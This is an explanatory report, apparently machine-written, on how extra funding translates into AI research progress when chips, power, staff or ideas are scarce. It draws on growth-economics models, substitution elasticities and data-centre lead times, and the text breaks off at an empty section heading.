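# Does more funding speed up AI research when computing power, data, staff or ideas are scarce?

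## What does it mean for AI research to be held back by a prerequisite?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research looks for ways to build AI models that can do more, or do the same at lower cost. Much of it takes place in frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before the research can advance, it needs computer chips and the electricity to run them, data for models to learn from, trained staff, and ideas worth trying. Money can buy some of these prerequisites at once, some only after years, and some not at all. Whether extra funding speeds up research therefore depends on which prerequisite is scarce and why.

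### What the work uses up

Building a frontier model takes engineering and research, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

In a typical experiment, researchers change something about how a model learns, train a model with the change, and compare it with one trained the old way. They often use a small model to save money. Thinking of the change takes a researcher's time and judgement, and testing it takes compute (computing power), which people count in arithmetic operations or in chips. Ideas that work at small scale then need trials at larger, more expensive scales, because some stop working there.

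The final training run produces the model that customers see. It has two stages, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining uses up text, reinforcement learning uses up tasks whose answers can be graded, and both use a great deal of compute.

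The final run nonetheless accounts for less than half of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. These estimates are rough, and they measure dollars rather than operations; chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, a laboratory that is short of compute is probably short mainly of compute for experiments. In this report, "research compute" means compute for experiments, as distinct from compute for final runs and for serving customers.

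The experiments mostly yield algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory can improve its models by buying more compute or by finding better methods, but the search for methods needs compute too, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats shortages of compute for training and for experiments as separate obstacles. AI agents now do part of the research, and running them takes a further share of the chips.

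### When a prerequisite binds

A prerequisite is binding when its shortage currently limits progress, so that adding more of the other prerequisites helps little. A prerequisite can be scarce without being binding. For example, a laboratory may pay high prices for chips and still own more than its researchers can use.

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers who each design three experiments a week, but its chips can run only twenty of those thirty experiments. If the laboratory spends a new grant on five more researchers, the number of designs rises to forty-five, but it still completes only twenty experiments a week and the backlog grows faster. If it doubles its chips instead, it can run forty experiments, but the ten researchers design only thirty, so it completes thirty and the number of researchers becomes the limit. This assumes that the building has enough electricity. If the power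 supply can support chips for only twenty-five experiments a week, the laboratory completes twenty-five and most of the new chips sit idle.

Economists measure such responses with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent and everything else stays the same. At the start, one per cent more chips gives the laboratory one per cent more experiments, an elasticity of 1, while one per cent more researchers gives it no more experiments, an elasticity of 0. Once the laboratory has doubled its chips, and if it still has enough power, the elasticity for chips falls to 0 and the elasticity for researchers rises to 1. An elasticity measured last year can therefore be wrong this year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect theirs to fall if some input fails to keep up.

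The invented laboratory is more constrained than a real one because it cannot trade one input for another. Its chips and researchers are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes real AI research in much the same way. Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and without researchers there is nothing worthwhile to run on the chips. But inputs can also be substitutes, meaning that more of one can replace the other. A thoughtful researcher can drop a bad idea before it uses any compute. Compute can also replace researchers' work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The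 agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the agents only partly replaced researchers.

How far one research input can replace another in general is still disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses records from four AI companies and finds that computing power and research labor are strong substitutes under one set of assumptions and strong complements under another.

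In practice, easing one shortage can expose another. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) reported that the company was limited by electric power and by how fast it could build near a power supply. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) Spending another billion dollars on chips at that moment would only have added to Microsoft's unused stock. The investor Tunguz has collected similar remarks by date. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2025 that the company was "out of GPUs", and a year later Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent, named power, land and supply chains together as constraints. These remarks come from different companies and were selected by one person, so they can't prove that one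 shortage followed another. Nadella's idle chips are better evidence, because unused stock is about the clearest sign that something other than chips is the limit.

The same happens with labour. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by the company's AI model, Claude. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, each researcher's total output had at least doubled. As coding speeds up, the other steps limit research more. Anthropic warned that people might not be able to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck there. Faster researchers also want to run more experiments, which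 Tadepalli argues gives the laboratory a strong reason to buy more research compute.

It is hard to tell from outside a company which prerequisite is holding its research back. The most thorough attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on unusual access to the company. One of its main findings, as summarized by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. Something always limits the current speed, so the finding means that whatever limits it at Anthropic has been easing fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. The finding deserves some caution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cunningham and colleagues count the split of laboratories'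 research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI agents among the biggest unknowns in the subject. Part of that split may become public, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things for the public to track.

### Four reasons for a shortage

The effect of more money depends on why researchers lack a chip. A university may be unable to afford it, while a frontier laboratory has ordered the same chip and is waiting for it, and a company in a sanctioned country isn't allowed to buy it. A much better chip may be unavailable because nobody knows how to make one.

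When a laboratory lacks only money, more funding speeds up its research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million over a year that began in late 2024. MiniMax gets all of this compute from cloud services, so with a larger budget it could run more experiments about as soon as a provider found the machines. The faster pace would last only as long as the extra funding, though the staff would keep some of what they learned from the experiments.

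Funding takes longer to speed up research when the supplier cannot deliver yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as ahead of supply. During such a shortage, money offered today mostly determines who gets the existing chips. Over several years it can increase the supply by paying for factories, power stations and the training of specialists. TechRadar reports that AI companies have been turning to nuclear power, and that OpenAI has urged the government to expand electricity generation massively. None of that helps an experiment planned for next month. In a remark collected by Tunguz, Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, said in February 2026 that he expected no relief until 2028. A funder facing such a shortage is paying for research that will happen some years from now.

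A law can also forbid the purchase of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that governments may use their control over compute to limit a rival's progress or to keep dangerous systems from criminals and terrorists. As long as enforcement works, a bigger budget can't buy the forbidden chips. It can fund research into methods that need fewer of them, and the paper grants that such methods may in time weaken the controls, because governments might no longer be able to monitor all the compute that matters. But finding those methods takes experiments that need compute, so the ban slows that research too. In the longer run, money can build up a domestic supplier or pay for lobbying against the law, but both take time, and the lobbying may fail however much is spent.

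The last reason is that nobody yet knows how to make the missing thing, so there is no seller to pay. For example, Anthropic says that training AI on more data with more compute might never give it the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. AI would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Funders can pay for more people and more attempts, but they can't decide when someone will find it. How much this matters depends on how often research waits for such an idea. Anthropic thinks it rarely does, because big ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that tools and resources speed up directly. The company sells AI and has an interest in that view, but the description fits the budgets above, in which most of the compute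 goes to experiments.

### One laboratory's money and the whole field's

The discussion so far has covered funding for a single laboratory. Laboratories buy from the same suppliers, so adding up what each could do with more money gives the wrong estimate of what the whole field could do.

Suppose 100,000 chips are for sale worldwide this quarter and no more can be made in time. Ten laboratories each spend $300 million on them, so the price settles at $30,000 a chip and each laboratory gets 10,000. If one laboratory doubles its budget, the price rises to $33,000. That laboratory benefits from the extra money, getting about 18,200 chips, while its nine rivals get about 9,100 each. But if all ten double their budgets, the price rises to $60,000 and each still gets 10,000 chips.

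Cunningham and colleagues treat a growing AI company as able to buy more chips and data without much effect on prices. They also split growth in research spending into growth in the prices of inputs and growth in their quantities. If the field spends 10% more while its chips and staff cost 8% more, its research effort, the combined amount of labour and research compute, has risen by about 2%. This subtraction is difficult for AI because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, so no ready-made price index fits.

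The supply of chips doesn't stay fixed for long. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over a similar period, by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth in dollars and growth in computing power aren't exactly comparable, but a company growing at Anthropic's pace is probably taking a larger share of what the world makes. One company can do that for years, but all laboratories together can't, and their combined money helps only as far as it draws in new supply or bids chips and people away from other uses.

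An investor who backs one company may care only about that company's larger share of the chips. A government or charity that wants to know how fast AI as a whole will advance also has to consider what rivals lose by getting fewer. The field can still gain, because discoveries spread. Competitors can pick up what works from publications and rumours, or by training on a leading model's answers, and Epoch AI adds that researchers carry ideas in both directions between compute-rich and compute-poor laboratories. Copying doesn't replace all of a company's own research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. But if the highest bidder uses its extra chips to find a method its rivals would have missed, and they later copy it, the field ends up somewhat ahead with the same number of chips.

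## What does economic theory predict when one input is scarce?

The invented laboratory reached its limits abruptly, but real shortages usually take effect more gradually. Economists model this with a chain of steps in which money buys people and machines, people and machines together make up research effort, and research effort produces discoveries. Extra money can become less effective at every step. The last step is the best studied, so it comes first here.

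### From effort to discoveries

Most of this work builds on an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In earlier models of economic growth, a country that doubled its number of researchers for good would also double its growth rate for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised economies looks nothing like that. Research had expanded enormously, yet Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found no large lasting change in US growth rates. The replacement was, in essence:

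discoveries per year = θ · A^φ · R^λ

Here A is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for the efficiency of training methods, so A doubles when a model of the same ability needs half the compute. R is research effort, θ (theta) only sets the units, and the argument is about the two exponents.

λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 1, twice the effort at one time yields twice the discoveries. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort yields only 1.41 times as many, for instance because teams unknowingly duplicate one another's work.

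φ (phi) describes what past discoveries do to the search for new ones. When φ is above zero they help, as a better microscope helps a biologist. When it is below zero they get in the way, because researchers found the easy things first. At zero they make no difference.

Suppose that λ = 1 and φ = 0, and that a field's technology stands at 100 and its researchers add 10 points a year. If funders permanently double the research effort, the researchers add 20 points a year, and growth in the first year rises from 10% to 20%. Growth then slows, because 20 points is a shrinking percentage of a rising total. After ten years, the technology stands at 300 instead of 200. After a hundred years, it stands at 2,100 instead of 1,100, and it grows by just under 1% a year with or without the extra money. The extra effort has made the technology almost twice as good as it would have been, and the ratio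 will keep approaching two without reaching it.

If effort R is constant and φ is below 1, solving the equation shows that after t years A^(1−φ) equals its starting value plus (1−φ)·θ·R^λ·t. The starting value matters less over time, so A^(1−φ) becomes roughly proportional to R^λ, and A to R^(λ/(1−φ)). Permanently doubling R therefore makes A, in the long run, 2^(λ/(1−φ)) times what it would otherwise have been. The earlier models in effect set φ to 1, so that each discovery made the next one easier by just enough to keep percentage growth from fading. With any lower φ, steady growth takes steadily rising effort. If R grows by n per cent a year, A's growth settles at about λn/(1−φ) per cent a year.

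### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists can estimate φ by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) did this for the US economy and for a range of industries, products and firms. It found that effort had risen steeply while progress per unit of effort had fallen sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. By the end of the data, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

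Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, used these records to calculate 1−φ, assuming that λ is 1. The value is about 0.2 for chips, about 3 for the whole US economy, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chip density doubled about twenty times between 1971 and 2010, a roughly millionfold increase. To keep growth steady, effort has to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ), and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16, close to the 18-fold increase in effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

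The famous case, computer chips, is therefore the mildest. Research effort rose 18-fold, but it helped to produce a millionfold improvement. Doubling research effort permanently would, by the formula above, eventually multiply chip density by 32, the technology of the US economy by 1.26 and that of corn or soybean farming by only about 1.1.

AI seems to lie somewhere between chips and the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues put λ/(1−φ) at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both grown roughly threefold a year. They had to guess how laboratories divide their spending, so the figure is rough. If it is right, a permanent doubling of research effort would eventually make methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With methods improving threefold a year, that is a lead of seven or eight months.

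How long the extra growth lasts depends on 1−φ and on how fast technology normally improves. Jones considers an economy whose technology normally improves by 1% a year and suddenly improves by 2%, which is the effect of doubling research effort when λ is 1. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if 1−φ is 3, after 41 years if it is 1, and after 203 years if it is 0.2. These times shrink in proportion as normal growth gets faster. With threefold annual progress and both λ and 1−φ equal to 1, the same formula gives between four and five months. An AI funder who doubles research effort should then expect a burst of faster progress, after which technology stays ahead of where it would have been but improves at about the old pace, unless effort keeps growing faster than before.

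A lasting lead can still matter a great deal. In Jones's rough accounts for the United States since 1950, income per person grew by about 2% a year, and the rising share of people doing research contributed about 0.7 percentage points of that. In the model, this contribution disappears in the very long run because the share can't rise forever, but it has lasted for more than half a century.

### When compute stays fixed

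So far R has been a single quantity. In AI it combines labour L with research compute C, and the usual way to combine them is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

R = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses this version. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts relative to labour. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so R is instead given by the formula's limit, C^γ · L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs doubles R for any value of σ. The invented laboratory is the extreme case σ = 0, in which neither input can replace any of the other.

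In this example, γ is one half, each input starts at one unit, and compute stays fixed while labour grows. With σ = 5/6, the inner exponent is −0.2 and the outer one is −5. Doubling labour reduces its term from 1 to 2^(−0.2), or 0.871. The average of the two terms is then 0.935, and raising that to the power −5 gives research effort of 1.40 times its starting level. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the average approaches one half, so research effort approaches but never exceeds (1/2)^(−5), or 32, times its starting level.

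Research effort relative to the start, with compute fixed:

| σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 1.40 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no limit |

Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in every row of the table. Research effort can be measured only roughly, so a laboratory whose effort rose by 40% after it doubled its staff could not tell whether it faced a distant ceiling or none at all. This is a problem because economists have mostly estimated σ from small changes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the ratio of labour to capital in such data often varies only about twofold, whereas automated AI research could raise labour many thousandfold. The paper converts economists'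 estimates from other industries into ceilings that range from about 2 to about 100.

The ceiling on research effort can also be far away. With σ = 5/6, a hundred times the labour multiplies effort by only 6, out of a possible 32, so a funder would notice poor returns long before reaching the limit. Discovery may speed up by less than effort increases. If λ is 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies effort by about 2.8 but the speed of discovery by only about 1.7.

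The same formula measures how much a scarce input limits research. If labour has already grown tenfold and compute hasn't grown at all, then with σ = 1/2, doubling labour again raises research effort by about 5%, while doubling compute raises it by 83%. With σ = 5/6, the gap is much smaller, at 29% against 51%. More labour still helps in both cases, but compute is the better purchase if both doublings cost the same.

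Cunningham and colleagues use input prices to derive a rule for how much each input adds to research effort. If a laboratory divides its budget to get the most research for its money, one per cent more of an input raises effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. For a laboratory that spends 70% of its budget on compute, one per cent more compute would raise effort by 0.7%, and one per cent more of everything else would raise it by 0.3%. If the laboratory has misjudged the split, the shares reflect only what its managers believe each input contributes. The rule also assumes that the laboratory can buy as much as it likes at the going price, which is doubtful during a shortage.

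For AI research itself, the disputed estimates of σ lie too far apart to choose a row of the table.

### What a doubled budget buys

The table measures labour and compute in quantities, but a funder supplies money. For the field as a whole, how much more labour or compute extra money buys depends on the supply elasticity η (eta), the percentage increase in the quantity sellers offer when the price rises by one per cent. If quantity is proportional to price^η, then total spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to price^(1+η), so quantity is proportional to spending^(η/(1+η)).

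If the scarce input has a constant price elasticity of supply, η, doubling the field's spending multiplies the quantity it gets by 2^(η/(1+η)). With η = 0.1, roughly the elasticity of a supplier whose factories are already full, the field gets 1.07 times as much and pays 88% more for each unit. With η = 5, it gets 1.78 times as much and pays 12% more. With η = 0, the whole increase goes to higher prices, as it did when ten laboratories bid for the same 100,000 chips.

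In a made-up example, the field doubles its spending on chips and on researchers. Chips have η = 0.1 and researchers have η = 1, so compute rises by 7% and labour by 41%. With equal weights, research effort rises by about a fifth, whether σ is 1/2 or 5/6. If λ/(1−φ) is 1, methods end up only about a fifth better than they would have been without the extra spending. If suppliers have several years to respond, so that η reaches 5 for both inputs, the same doubled budget raises effort by 78%. The difference comes entirely from the suppliers' response, because the assumptions about researchers and ideas are otherwise the same.

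### Steps that must wait for one another

These formulas use quantities per year and leave out the order in which work happens. Some work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. If a project takes 12 months and 8 of them are serial, more funding can speed up only the other 4. Doing that part twice as fast cuts the project to 10 months, and doing it ten times as fast cuts it to 8.4, but no amount of funding can bring it below 8. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which comes from the problem of splitting a calculation among many processors.

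Serial time sets a minimum length for a project, but the parallelisation penalty does not. With λ = 0.5, enough extra effort can still make discovery arbitrarily fast, though each further increase in speed takes more effort than the last.

The floor on project time matters more when projects build on one another. Five unrelated projects can run at once, so a field with more money can finish five in the 12 months it used to take to finish one, and serial time only delays the first results. If each project builds on the one before, the five take 60 months, and unlimited money cuts that only to 40. A faster kind of chip or a better test might shorten the serial steps themselves, but someone would have to invent it first.

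### Weak links

Research has many more than two inputs, and economists have extended the reasoning to long lists of tasks. When tasks are complements, the worst-performed one holds back the total. Jones likes to illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). It was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, however good the other parts were.

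Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this to research. In their model, discoveries come from a range of tasks with σ below 1, and machines take over some of them. As machines become abundant, the automated tasks stop limiting research, and the pace of discovery becomes proportional to the number of people doing the rest. Automating another batch of tasks then gives a one-time lift, much like the doubling of R above. With σ equal to 1, the same batch would raise growth permanently. With σ above 1, people would not be essential to research, and accumulating ordinary machines would be enough for explosive growth even without AI. This is one reason the three economists regard σ below 1 as the natural case.

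Their argument still allows growth to continue without new researchers. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort can keep growing. For example, a hundred people spread over a hundred tasks have one person on each, and once machines do half of the tasks, there are two people on each remaining task. By the same argument, though, making a few tasks ever cheaper while leaving the others alone can't produce rapid progress.

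Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that would remain even if machines did everything. The search for ideas may get harder, as φ already allows. They compare it to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't change "what is in the pond". A law of nature may also limit some essential process. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power stations, whose efficiency is limited by physics, improved only modestly. An industry that needs both will spend a growing share of its money on the one that improves slowly, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

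The history of computing gives the argument some support. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

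Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens when some set of tasks becomes unlimited and free. If those tasks previously accounted for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would add about 2% to output with σ = 1/2, and less with their preferred σ of 0.3. With s = 1/2, the formula gives the ceilings of 2 and 32 in the table above. The same formula can be applied to a laboratory. Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of its research costs and AI makes code free and unlimited. Research effort then rises by 10% if σ is 0.3, rises by 25% if σ is 1/2, and triples if σ is 5/6.

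Weak links can also exist within a technology. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two necessary processes, whose compute requirements add together. If each uses half of the compute and researchers reduce one to almost none, the method becomes almost twice as efficient, but further gains then require improving the other process.

The prediction depends heavily on how low σ is, and the evidence on that comes from outside AI research. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of capital and labour across the economy, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the true σ between tasks is even lower, because firms in those studies could also move tasks from people to machines. Forethought argues that bottlenecks in AI research will be weaker than such studies suggest, partly because estimates over longer periods are closer to 1. These positions are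 partly compatible, because inputs are hard to swap while the division of work is fixed but become easier to swap as people reorganise the work around whatever is plentiful. A low σ is therefore a fair guide to the first year of a funding surge but probably too pessimistic for the tenth. Forethought adds that AI systems doing research might think fast enough to reorganise their work in days or weeks, which is speculative but not contradicted by the older data.

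### Inputs that money can create

The most important omission is that the supply of compute can grow. The ceiling of 32, or of 2, assumes that it stays fixed, which is close to true over a few months. Over several years, money can add to the supply, and if compute doubles, so does the most that unlimited labour can achieve. The supply elasticity η accounts for part of this, but it has to be small for this quarter's chips and much larger for those of 2030, so a single value misses the timing.

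At the other extreme, Jones and Tonetti's model of the future treats research effort as a fixed share of everything the economy produces, so research spending is never limited by a shortage of chips or people specific to research. Even there, weak links, the tasks not yet automated, slow growth. When automation continues at its historical pace, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these preliminary simulations speculative. Their historical analysis rests on more data. They estimate that if American firms had kept automating only the tasks already automated in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth in private business would have been lost, though that figure relies on an AI model's estimates of which tasks machines took over and when. By this account,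 most of the gain came from firms paying to remove weak links by automating new tasks.

The supply of researchers can also grow. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor or because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. Spending on schools and scholarships can bring more such people into research, though this takes a decade or two. Better methods can also make a scarce input go further. If they halve the compute that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Forethought considers this one of the main reasons why research could grow even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and so keep growing. The simple economic models also leave out AI's revenue, which can pay for more compute and data.

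Ideas fit the models least well. In Jones's equation, discoveries arrive as a smooth flow that rises with effort, and θ is low both for a field that can't advance without one particular insight and for a field where all the work is merely difficult. Doubling the budget produces a predictable amount of extra progress only in the second kind of field, and a funder can't use the equation to tell the two apart.

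## Can money buy computing power faster?

A laboratory can rent a working chip within days, but a new chip factory takes four or five years to build. The time needed to turn extra money into computing power therefore depends mostly on how much the buyer wants.

### From a dollar to a working chip

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a laboratory has to wait at different levels of spending:

| What the laboratory needs | Spending on compute | Wait |
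|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| More machines in an existing chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

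Large amounts of computing power take longer to get than small amounts because the buyer has to pay for new capacity and wait for it to be built. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand of their existing chips at a few days' notice, which is enough to train a model on roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. A laboratory that wants tens of thousands of chips usually buys them. Meta waited about six months for 10,000.

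Hundreds of thousands of chips need a new data centre, which can take months or years to build. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one), is likely to take four or five years.

Electricity supply often delays new data centres. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so developers look for sites that already have a large power connection. TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that now builds AI data centres, is building one for Anthropic on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Kentucky. Anthropic signed the lease in July 2026. TeraWulf expects the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and the rest in 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*).

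Chip factories take the longest to build or expand. An existing factory can add machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, but delivery takes 12 to 18 months, and the factory then has to install and tune them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expected to spend about three years building a plant in Arizona, and permits can add years before construction starts. A finished AI chip needs a processor, stacks of fast memory, and advanced packaging, a delicate assembly step that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names packaging and memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Anyone who bought extra processors that year would have had to store them until the memory arrived.

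In 2026, rented computing power, new chips and sites for data centres were all in short supply. Renting is normally the quick way to get computing power, but the price of a GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips were still scarce in November. Developers also struggled to find places that would accept data centres. More than 500 American localities had banned them by July, according to Stan's *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (2026). A bigger budget doesn't lift a ban, though it can pay for a search elsewhere. Epoch AI expects lengthening waits to slow the growth of computing power, but its *AI scaling* reports that the record computing power of a single data centre was still doubling every seven months in June.

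Because of these waits, much of a lab's compute this year results from decisions it made a year or two ago. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players" and called this responsible. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the commentator Kim argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it. Within months, Anthropic was looking for compute that someone else had already installed.

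### More chips, or dearer chips?

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so their compute bills are mostly rent. The threefold and fourfold yearly growth in those bills could reflect more chips, better chips or higher rents.

Up to the end of 2025, most of the growth in spending on computing power went on more and better chips. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents. It was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. So its compute roughly quadrupled in a year, while its spending a little more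 than doubled. The dates don't quite match, and a growing company's capacity at the end of December is larger than the average capacity it paid for during the year. Even so, higher prices can't have accounted for much of the extra spending. Compute grew faster than spending partly because AI chips have historically given buyers about 30% more computing per dollar each year.

The price of renting AI chips rose in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI paid 30% more for every chip-hour, three times the money would buy 2.3 times as many chip-hours. Its computing power will probably grow by more than that, because long contracts protect it from some of the price increase and newer chips do more work per hour. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have five to six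 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, around three times as much as a year earlier, and Epoch AI thinks better chips could turn that into about four times the computing power.

Buyers who need computing power quickly pay more for it. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. If the full sum went on Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount, because the price also covers part of Colossus 2. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had about a million H100-equivalents on average, which works out at less than $2 an hour for each. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

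Anthropic got this compute quickly because the chips were already running and xAI gave them up. In the short run, the deal moved compute from one laboratory to another without increasing the field's total. Some of Anthropic's rent may help xAI pay for its expansion of Colossus 2, but that capacity will come later.

The leading laboratories can keep growing this way for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served smaller AI companies or ran systems such as those that choose what people see on social media. If the two leaders start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. By then, little compute would be left to bid away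 from other users, and the leaders' growth would depend almost entirely on how fast the world makes chips.

World production of computing power has responded strongly to money so far. Hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and the industry installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. In the supply formula, η for the field as a whole was well above zero over a year or more.

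Rents still rose by 30% because demand grew even faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, as growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and noted that some of it went on leases and power contracts for later years, which add no usable capacity yet. The rise in rents therefore doesn't prove that the extra money bought nothing.

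### Was money itself scarce?

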